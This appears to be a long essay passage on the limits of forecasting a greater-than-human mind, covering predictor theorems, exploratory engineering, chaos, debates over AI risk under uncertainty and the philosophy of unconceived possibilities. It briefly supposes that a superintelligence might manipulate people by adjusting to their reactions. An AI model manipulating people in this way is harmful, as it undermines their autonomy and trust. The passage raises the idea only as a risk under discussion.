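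Legg first shows that every predictor fails completely on some sequence. Take any predictor p and let each digit be the opposite of its guess:

xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ)

For example, suppose that a predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The rule gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the predictor is wrong every time, even though the pattern is easy to continue. A program for the contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

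A powerful predictor therefore cannot be simple. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least roughly n. If its complexity were much lower, the contrary sequence would be among those it was supposed to learn.

Such predictors exist for every n. There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and h of them generate endless sequences. Legg's predictor contains the number h. To guess the next digit, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have produced enough digits, then uses the next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Eventually only the h endless programs can produce enough digits, those that disagree with the observed sequence are ruled out, and the predictor stops making mistakes.

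Finding h is difficult because no general method can determine which programs will go on producing digits for ever. If n is 10, there are at most 2,047 programs, so h must be one of 2,048 numbers. Someone could write 2,048 versions of the predictor, one for each number, and be certain that at least one worked without knowing which.

For large n, nobody could ever prove which programs can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. Suppose some consistent formal system contained a proof that a particular program could do this when n is one million. A short program could then search the system's proofs one by one until it found such a proof, and print the predictor it described. This search program would need only a fixed set of instructions plus about 20 bits to specify the number one million, so the predictor would have a very short description. But the predictor's complexity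 must be about a million bits, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system the limit is reached when n is around 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of ordinary text.

So even if a greater mind were this powerful a predictor, people could not prove it. They would have to judge it by its record, as they judge chess players. Legg likewise expects that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

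It is less clear how much the theorems matter in practice. They concern predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, with unlimited time and data. Legg shows that the sequences that demand a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, because again and again, computing the nth digit takes at least 2ⁿ steps. When n is 300, 2ⁿ already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nature may contain no such sequences. But reversing a predictor's guesses takes hardly any more time than making them, so even a superintelligence could be wrong every time about a rival that had a copy of it and wanted to be unpredictable.

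### Lower bounds from exploratory engineering

One can look for things that a greater mind could at least achieve, rather than predict exactly what it will achieve. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, proposed a method he called *exploratory engineering*. The engineer designs something that nobody can yet build and checks whether it would work according to established physics. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his example of space rockets. In the early 20th century nobody had the skills to make large aerospace vehicles, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the question were confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

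The calculation starts from an equation that the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. A rocket that starts with mass m₀, burns fuel until it has mass m₁, and expels its exhaust at speed u gains a speed of

v = u × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An orbit close to the Earth requires a speed of about 8 kilometres per second. Leaving aside gravity and air resistance, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second must start with e², or about 7.4, times its final mass. With an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, it would have to start with e⁸, or nearly 3,000, times its final mass. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would be good enough for space travel and that gunpowder would not. As Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out, this was 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

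Muehlhauser and Hibbard give another example. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that known physics allowed someone to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on a smaller area.

These are the successes that people remember, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, admits that the method might look much worse if we could see all the failures. A design can contain a mistake that nobody notices until someone tries to build it. Even a sound design does not show whether anyone will want to build it, or when they will.

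But the method suits minds that nobody understands. Epoch AI imagines a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. If one could show that these systems would be able to build some technology within a few years, then a billion much smarter systems could surely build it too. We don't need to know how the smarter systems think, because they could always build it the way the expert-level systems would. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt at such an analysis, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

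### Upper bounds from physical law and chaos

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, suggests that people can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. For example, chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no mind could use them to turn lead into gold. In his own reply to Vinge, Bostrom predicts that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He takes it that the technology is possible and that nothing can go faster than light, but he must also assume that the superintelligence would want to spread.

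A bound of this kind is only as reliable as the physics behind it. The 11th-century householder might have been sure that nothing could make a room colder than the air and water around it. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, and that nobody should assume theirs is the first generation to have the true laws of the universe. This justifies caution, but some laws have survived far more tests than others. Stating the bound narrowly also helps. Physicists can turn other elements into gold by nuclear reactions, but it is still true that chemistry cannot.

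In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to look for upper bounds on what an intelligence could achieve. They point out that a task may leave little room to improve on human performance, either because it is so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. They put many predictions about chaotic systems in the hard group, because small uncertainties in these systems grow exponentially.

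In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Heninger works out an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Suppose that there is a small uncertainty, db, in how far off-centre the ball strikes a disk. Because the disk is curved, the uncertainty changes the angle of the bounce, and by the time the ball reaches the next disk it has grown to at least

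(2L ÷ R) × db = 5 × db

After 12 bounces, the error in the ball's position has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. If the error began as the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it is now 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Even before that limit, measuring the position a million times more precisely lets a player predict fewer than nine more bounces.

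This limits how well anyone can predict the ball's path, but it does not show how well a greater mind could play pinball. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page objects that Heninger's calculation concerns an idealised table with no player. Heninger notes that the best players catch the ball on their flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time where its motion is chaotic. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply, adds that one can sometimes remove the chaos. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. The reply also points out that humans have achieved a great deal in a world full of chaos. Anyone arguing that a greater mind could achieve little more would have to show that humans have already found most of what is predictable.

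It can also be hard to tell where the limit lies. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, and meteorologists have long put the theoretical limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the error at 10 days by an average of 86%. In 61 forecasts adjusted over a longer period, some skill lasted for 33 days.

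Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since the method uses the later weather to find the right starting conditions. The adjustments may also partly make up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, the error fell by at most 21% on average. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. It is therefore too early to say that a greater mind could forecast the weather a month ahead, or that no mind could forecast it beyond two weeks.

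When chaos rules out a detailed forecast, general patterns are often still predictable. Anyone with the weather records can say how often it rains in London in November, though nobody may ever be able to predict a year in advance whether it will rain there on a given afternoon.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which could make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. This unpredictability might offer some protection against a plan that depended on foreseeing every reaction months ahead, but a manipulator can watch what happens and adjust its next move.

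## What follows from saying "we don't know"

Saying "we don't know" what a greater mind would do can be the most accurate answer, though it can also be a way to avoid thinking. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow relies on decades of weather records. Nobody has a record of what happens after a species builds minds greater than its own, so someone who gives a 70% chance of disaster, or of a golden age, has mostly made the number up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who held that when we have little or no information, even clever and thorough reasoning cannot pick out the most probable hypothesis.

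People can also suspend judgement about things they cannot conceive. Jane Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, uses the example of what the Earth's core is made of. Anyone who understands that question can suspend judgement about it, even someone who has never heard of sulphur and so cannot consider the answer "sulphur". In the same way, people can understand the question of what a greater mind would want and leave it open, even if no human could understand the answer.

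### Having no view and suspending judgement

*Suspension of judgement* means considering a question and settling on neither answer. It is more than a lack of belief. Friedman points out in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it, because they were unaware of the question.

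Someone can think about a question, reach no belief, and still not have suspended judgement. Friedman asks her readers whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgement. Another begins to think about it, but the plumber calls and he forgets the question. Neither has a belief, but only the first has taken a position. Friedman borrows the phrase "committed neutrality" to describe that position.

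In her later paper, Friedman compares suspending judgement to being curious. It makes little sense to be curious, or to suspend judgement, about something one already knows. She thinks both attitudes also involve some interest in getting the answer. The philosopher Matthew McGrath objects that a person might suspend judgement and stop inquiring because the evidence is too messy to be worth more effort. Friedman replies that curious people don't always investigate either. If she is right, "we don't know" is an odd reason to lose interest in a question.

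### Equal credence and the partition problem

A person who must give a number may try to be neutral by giving every possible outcome the same credence, but the result depends on how they divide up the outcomes. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Someone who has no idea what will come out next might list two outcomes, toothpaste and something else, and give each a credence of 1/2. If they instead split "something else" into another jellyfish and anything that is neither toothpaste nor a jellyfish, each of the three outcomes gets 1/3, so their credence in toothpaste falls even though they have learned nothing new about the bag.

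Even when a question seems to have a natural division, another may be just as reasonable. Suppose we know only that ice takes between one and two hours to fall through a cloud one kilometre thick. If we treat equal stretches of time alike, our credence that the ice takes less than 90 minutes is 1/2. But we could equally well describe the ice by its speed, which lies between 0.5 and 1 kilometre per hour. Taking less than 90 minutes means falling faster than 2/3 of a kilometre per hour, and if we treat equal stretches of speed alike, our credence in that is 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Jake Chandler with the general argument and notes that climate scientists use both quantities.

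### What a range avoids and what it costs

Some philosophers therefore allow a range of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this range as a committee whose members each have precise credences. If the members' credences in a claim run from 0.2 to 0.7, that is the person's range. One member could divide the stranger's bag into two outcomes and another into three, and the person would not have to choose between them.

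A range can also show how much evidence there is. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another has never been tossed and may be heavily biased. With single numbers, the credence in heads is 0.5 for both coins. With ranges, it is very close to 0.5 for the first coin and anywhere from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference in evidence shows up after another toss. By Laplace's rule of succession, one more head moves the credence from 0.5 to 52/103, or about 0.505, for the familiar coin, but from 0.5 to 2/3 for the new one. This doesn't explain, though, why someone would prefer to bet on the familiar coin now.

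Someone with a single credence must also find at least one side of every bet acceptable, but someone whose range is 0.2 to 0.7 need not. They might pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, sell one for 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Refusing to trade looks more like not knowing than having a credence of 0.5 does.

Elga objects that such a person can turn down free money. Suppose someone offers two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

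Bet A: lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false.

Bet B: win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false.

Together the two bets pay $5 whatever happens. For a person with a single credence p in H, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. That person will accept A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and so will always accept at least one. But with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the committee disagrees about each bet, and it seems permissible to refuse A and then B. Elga thinks that no rational person who knew both bets were coming would do that.

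Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people who use ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks that Elga has not made his case. Taking both bets is better than taking neither on every probability in the range, so a person who knows that both will be offered can plan to take them. But most important choices don't include a guaranteed gain like the $5 here. Bradley, who defends ranges in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, surveys the rules for choosing with them and concludes that decisions under severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

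Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn. In the blind villagers' test, ten correct answers raised a credence of 0.01 in the traveller's extra sense to about 0.91. The same answers would raise a credence of one in a million to only about 0.001, so a committee that included both opinions would be more divided after the test than before. Thirty correct answers would bring both above 0.99. But if the committee includes members with starting credences arbitrarily close to 0, no number of correct answers will raise the bottom of the range above 0.

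If all of someone's ranges were that wide, they could hardly prefer any action to any other. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to the writer Anthony DiGiovanni's recent argument for ranges, treats this as a reason to doubt that argument. We can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to make the world worse, and we should give up any theory of credence that implies we can't.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

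In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen made a well-known case for admitting that we don't know what AI will bring. He argued that most living Americans have known only relative safety and no truly radical technological change. AI would end that, and he expected it to disrupt most people's lives but do much more good than bad on balance. He also argued that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of such a technology. When the printing press was new, nobody had any real idea what it would bring, and it brought both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. When people predict that AI may well destroy humanity, Cowen thinks the right response is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, rather than arguing with them on their own terms.

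He adds a reason to distrust long arguments for doom. Destroying is easier than creating, and it is also easier to describe. People who keep imagining the future from scratch find it harder and harder to see how everything fits together, while destruction stays easy to describe. So the longer they argue, the more pessimistic they become, and the more they believe they can predict what nobody can.

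Cowen then considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. The old stability is ending anyway, so people should ask whether they will at least get something in return. He argues that AI offers immense benefits and may help with other dangers. He thinks China would go ahead if America stopped, and he sees no prospect of international agreement. He still supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

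### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty would not reassure anyone. He looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three.

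One version argues that none of the perhaps hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, so a new one probably won't. Alexander answers with a different base rate. By his count, one human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time the newcomer wiped out its predecessor. His prehistory is very rough, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of base rate. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next invention kills everyone, and 13/14, or about 93%, that the next more intelligent species wipes out its predecessor. A greater artificial mind would be both an invention and a more intelligent successor, so either base rate could apply.

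Another version counts extinction as one scenario among many. If there are a hundred things the aliens might do, and killing everyone is one of them, this argument puts the risk at 1%. Listing another hundred harmless scenarios would then halve the risk, which is the partition problem again. Cowen may be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but many of them could end in extinction. If a hundred scenarios have a 1% chance each and people die out in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30%.

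The last version treats anything unproven as certainly false. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied this yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander's argument is weaker when he says what total uncertainty does require. He says that if we have no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it 50%. This is scenario counting with two scenarios. But if we also give 50% to the equally mysterious "bloxors are greeblic and trindled", we have to be certain that any greeblic bloxors are trindled. Alexander could reply that the second claim is obviously more demanding because it contains an "and". But a single word can also combine two conditions, as "bachelor" combines being unmarried and being a man, and for all we know "greeblic" does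 too.

He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who is comparing two courses of action rather than simply concluding that everything will be fine. If the future is equally unpredictable whether or not America builds AI, then that uncertainty is no reason to stop, and ordinary considerations such as cures and national power can decide the matter. A commenter on a related post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo reads Cowen similarly, taking his main point to be that our civilisation has done well by being optimistic about the unknown and letting people act on their own judgement, and should continue to do so.

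This is a much better argument, but no longer an argument from ignorance. Cowen has to know that the old stability will end soon, that China would not stop, that nations will not agree, and that a delay would not make AI safer. These are predictions about the medium term, which he says nobody can make well. Someone really agnostic about them would not know whether to go ahead with AI.

### Why ignorance doesn't support alarm either

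Pessimists sometimes make the opposite mistake. They argue that if we have no idea what a greater mind will do, we should expect something terrible, because almost all the ways of arranging the matter in the universe contain nothing that people value. But counting arrangements of matter is no better than counting scenarios. Almost all arrangements of steel and rubber are not bicycles, yet bicycle factories usually produce bicycles because their workers are trying to make them. We would have to study AI developers and their machines to find out whether the developers can produce a good result as reliably.

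The researcher Ben Garfinkel has noticed that people who study threats to human survival tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He says that when someone first hears about a possible threat, it can be reasonable to give a credence of about 10% that it will lead to disaster by default. If that credence is well judged, someone who came to understand such threats fully would find that nine out of ten would not lead to disaster by default. Studying a threat will therefore usually make it less frightening, but a threat that people cannot study will stay at 10%, and it may end up worrying them most only because nobody has been able to rule it out.

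Each side thus needs some further premise to get from "we don't know" to its conclusion. It may concern what happens by default:

- The reassured assume that new technologies usually turn out well and that AI is enough like the earlier ones.
- The alarmed assume that good outcomes are a small target, which people will miss unless they understand what they are building.

Or it may concern the burden of proof:

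- The reassured assume that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must first show that it is dangerous.
- The alarmed assume that anyone who wants to build it must first show that it is safe.

Cowen relies on both reassuring premises. According to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of a risk that is far from certain.

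The two kinds of premise need different support. Premises about the default course are factual, so evidence can count for or against them. For example, it is somewhat reassuring that so few inventions have killed even a tenth of humanity, but less so that none has killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to observe otherwise. A rule about the burden of proof only settles what people should do until they know more. It doesn't make the danger any more or less likely, just as a court that acquits a defendant for lack of proof has not found that he is probably innocent.

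Where the burden of proof should lie depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a precaution is sure to work and does a hundredth as much harm as the disaster it prevents. It is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 1%. Someone who puts that chance between 20% and 70% can take the precaution without narrowing the range, because all of it is above 1%. If the range runs from 0.1% to 70%, part of it is below 1%, so the range doesn't settle whether to take the precaution. Cowen would deny that the precaution works, since he expects other countries to build the AI anyway.

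### Ngo on Knightian uncertainty

*Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can attach known odds. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Ngo uses the term for flaws or gaps in a person's model of the world that they cannot allow for directly. He gives three ways in which a question about the distant future can go wrong:

- It can be ambiguous. If someone a century ago had asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years, they would not have said whether digital people count as human.
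- It can be confused, like the question of how heavy phlogiston is. Chemists once thought that burning things released this substance, but it does not exist.
- Its answer can be something the person asking cannot conceptualise. Someone 200 years ago who wondered which science would be moving fastest in 2023 could have gone through every science they knew or could imagine without thinking of computer science.

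Ngo believes that people have different customs for reporting their beliefs when their model may have gaps. Those who follow *inside view norms* report what the model implies without adjusting for possible gaps. Those who follow *Knightian norms* adjust for them first, so a person who cannot imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still give cooperation a credence of 10% or 30%.

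People who follow different customs talk past each other. Ngo imagines someone who says their credence in an AI catastrophe is 90%, because they see almost no plausible path to survival. The listener assumes the 90% already allows for everything the speaker may have overlooked, and replies that nobody can forecast such things so well. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss the paths to survival. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He advises people to describe their models instead, with sentences like "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". A listener can then ask about the paths, even if they would draw a different credence from the same model.

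In an endnote, Ngo explains how views about the burden of proof affect probability estimates. The clearest report would have three parts, such as 20% for catastrophe, 30% for no catastrophe and 50% for Knightian uncertainty. But people often give a single figure, which they get by adding the uncertain part to whichever side they think does not have the burden of proof. Two people with these same beliefs could therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 70%, only because they disagree about which side has to prove its case. A range of 20% to 70% would avoid this, and its width would show how much was unsettled.

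Ngo argues that it is not contradictory to put 50% on something unquantifiable, because people can base the figure on how good their evidence is instead of on what their model implies. They can ask how long they have studied a subject and how many of their predictions have come true. This gives them a rough idea of how often they miss something, but it does not show whether anyone can assign a probability to possibilities nobody has thought of.

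Several commenters doubt that the problem is mostly communication. One points out that Yudkowsky and Cowen disagree about how to reason about AI at all, and would still disagree if Yudkowsky said "at least 10%" instead of "over 90%". Another says that allowing for gaps in a model lowers a high credence in catastrophe only if one's beliefs apart from the model are more reassuring, and this commenter's are not. A third asks people who claim Knightian uncertainty about AI to claim it about similar questions too, rather than give confident forecasts when that is more convenient.

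### Did "we don't know" mean "not much will change"?

Alexander complains that people had used the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy for years about when powerful AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they assumed it was far away. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) provides a way to check something similar in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares various groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

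Some forecasts were far off. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 94% by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers from December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved one of those seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026.

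Todd's explanation of his own errors is the best evidence that uncertainty pulled forecasts towards little change. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would keep up that pace or return to the earlier one. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two. That is sensible for someone who considers both equally likely, but his doubts about the faster trend led him to expect less progress than that trend implied.

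Being unsure about a rate of growth can also be a reason to expect more growth on average. Suppose a company's revenue is equally likely to double once or three times. It will grow to either 2 or 8 times its present size, an average of 5, whereas revenue certain to double twice would grow to 4 times its present size.

The misses are weaker evidence of a general habit than the same number of independent misses would be, because many of them have the same cause. Someone who wrongly expected progress to slow down would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue. In the five formal forecasts that Todd scored himself, the result fell within his range three times and above it twice, but two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance.

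Expecting little change was also sometimes right. Most forecasters thought AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy, and it had not. A rule that people should expect upheaval whenever they are uncertain would have given the wrong forecast in this case.

Todd scored people who gave numbers, so he could not have scored someone who had only said "nobody knows." Cowen did not expect little change, since he had called AI a transformational advance in 2023. He considered extinction distant, but Todd's results cannot show whether Cowen was right about that. Humanity's survival to October 2026 was very likely on Cowen's view, but it was also likely on Alexander's, since a 33% chance of extinction at some point is compatible with surviving the first few years.

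## Whether a probability can be given to possibilities nobody has thought of

Someone who follows Ngo's advice might put 50% on "Knightian uncertainty", and part of that would go to possibilities they have never thought of. Probability theory may not allow this. Probabilities must add up to 1 only when the list of possibilities is complete. A doctor who gives a patient a 0.7 chance of having flu and a 0.3 chance of having malaria has no credence left for a disease she has never heard of.

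The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about this in a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Barnard said that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Savage agreed, but thought one could always complete the list by adding "something else". Philosophers, following Abner Shimony, call this entry the *catch-all hypothesis*. It is the hypothesis that none of the explanations thought of so far is true. The doctor could give it 0.1 and reduce flu to 0.63 and malaria to 0.27. If someone then discovers a new disease, she can give it part of the catch-all's probability and leave the rest for diseases still unknown, as a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a similar example.

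### A hypothesis without content

The catch-all hypothesis becomes a problem when evidence comes in, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of that evidence under every hypothesis on the list, including this one. Barnard asked Savage how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered himself that we do not know.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives a historical example in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*. In the early 19th century, physicists disagreed about whether light consisted of waves or particles. The wave theory implied that the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its centre, and it does. Suppose that a physicist had given the wave theory a credence of 0.5, the particle theory 0.3 and the catch-all 0.2, and that the particle theory ruled the spot out. If x is the probability of the spot under the catch-all, then

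P(wave theory | spot) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2x)

This is 1 if x is 0 and about 0.71 if x is 1. The probability of the catch-all would fall to 0 in the first case and rise to about 0.29 in the second.

Salmon calls x "totally intractable". The catch-all covers every theory nobody has thought of, including the great discoveries of later centuries. Some of these theories make the spot certain, but we can't infer from this how probable the spot is under all of them taken together. To estimate that, we would have to guess the future history of science. In this case the truth was in the catch-all, because the wave theory of the time required an ether filling all of space, and physicists later abandoned it.

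Salmon's solution is to compare only theories that somebody has stated. For two theories T₁ and T₂,

P(T₁ | E) ÷ P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) ÷ P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) ÷ P(E | T₂)]

The catch-all no longer appears in the calculation, but the result shows only how the two theories compare. If one is ten times as probable as the other, their credences could be 0.9 and 0.09, or 0.01 and 0.001. Barnard had already noticed that such comparisons never give the odds on a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe".

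Shimony also wanted probabilities to be calculated locally. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, quotes his view that each investigation marks out a limited area within which scientists can calculate them. In *Vindication*, Shimony also explains his principle that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough credence to have a chance of being preferred to its rivals. This protects new ideas from prejudice, but only after somebody has proposed them.

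Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that defining it as everything missing from a list seems to require some grasp of everything. They admit that this worry may rule out too much, since people have credences in many claims they cannot spell out. De Canson argues that the difficulty of choosing a number is no reason to reject catch-alls, and that becoming aware of a new possibility means dividing up a coarser one. She seems to be right that catch-alls make sense, since a police officer who has cleared all her suspects still understands the claim that somebody else stole the wallet.

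The officer can also roughly estimate its probability, because she knows how often thieves turn out to be people nobody suspected at first. Savage thought the credence in "something else" would usually be very small. Another statistician at the discussion, Dennis Lindley, called it ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

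### Darwin's missing alternative

The history of science gives some reason to side with Barnard. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly been able to conceive of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and that later scientists found radically different theories that the same evidence supported just as well. He called this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

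The problem affects anyone who reasons by elimination, ruling out theories and accepting whichever is left. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes this reasoning in terms of probability, with a catch-all hypothesis that covers theories nobody has thought of. Suppose two theories have credences of 0.4 each and the catch-all has 0.2. If an experiment refutes one theory, and its result is equally probable under the other theory and the catch-all, the surviving theory's credence rises to 0.67, but the catch-all's also rises, to 0.33. Ruling out a theory can therefore make it more likely that the truth is something nobody has thought of.

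Stanford's best-known case is pangenesis, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, or gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where they develop into parts like the ones they came from. A mother's nose would therefore help to cause her daughter's nose. The theory explained why children resemble their parents and how an animal might pass on the effects of using or neglecting an organ, as Darwin believed it could.

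In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford argues that Darwin overlooked a class of rival theories in which parent and child are alike because of a common cause. For example, a mother's nose and her daughter's could both develop from material passed down through the family, without the mother's nose having any effect on that material. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory of this kind within a decade, and modern genetics is another. Darwin's evidence supported such theories well, but he seems never to have considered one. Stanford argues that Galton and the biologist August Weismann then overlooked other alternatives.

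Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, observes that the historical part of this argument has the same form as the "pessimistic induction", the older argument that today's successful theories are probably false because so many earlier ones were. Scientific realists, who believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that we should trust only the parts of a theory that account for its success, and that later theories tend to keep those parts. Pangenesis was wrong about gemmules from every organ but right that parents pass on some material that shapes their children. This reply is a reasonable defence of science, but it doesn't make the catch-all any smaller, because the true theory was still missing from Darwin's list and he could hardly have known which parts of his own would last.

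Getting a number from this history is harder. In a review of the book, Votsis objects that three theories of heredity are too small a sample for conclusions about all of science, though he thinks it would be unfair to expect one book to cover much more. Laplace's rule would turn three failures out of three into a probability of 4/5 that the next theory also has an unconceived rival of this kind, but that figure means very little because three successive theories in one field are nothing like three random draws.

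Stanford's cases are also evidence only about theories that humans have not conceived yet, because historians can say what Darwin missed only if somebody later thought of it. No further research of this kind could show whether there are theories that humans could never conceive.

### The theorem of 1998

Economists had a different difficulty describing people who have never thought of some possibility. They usually represent uncertainty by a *state space*, a set of complete descriptions of how the world might be. A person knows something if it is true in every state the person considers possible.

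Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use the example of someone who contracts to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where they want it. The homeowner doesn't know about the restriction, and doesn't know that they don't know. This is *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all. Someone who was uncertain about the regulations would at least know that they didn't know the answer.

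Dekel and colleagues set three conditions for a person who is unaware of a possibility:

- The person does not know that it holds, and does not know that they do not know this.
- The person never knows that they are unaware of that particular possibility.
- The person is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then prove that nobody in a standard state space can meet these conditions and be unaware of anything, if people know whatever is true in every state. Suppose that the homeowner is unaware of the regulations:

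1. She must also be unaware of her own unawareness of them.
2. So she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of them.
3. But people never know that they are unaware of a particular possibility. "She does not know that she is unaware of the regulations" is therefore true in every state.
4. So there is something true in every state that she does not know, which contradicts the assumption.

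Weaker assumptions hardly help. If people know whatever follows from what they already know, then a person who is unaware of one possibility knows nothing at all. If we assume only that people know trivial truths about the possibilities they are aware of, such as that it will either rain or not rain, then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

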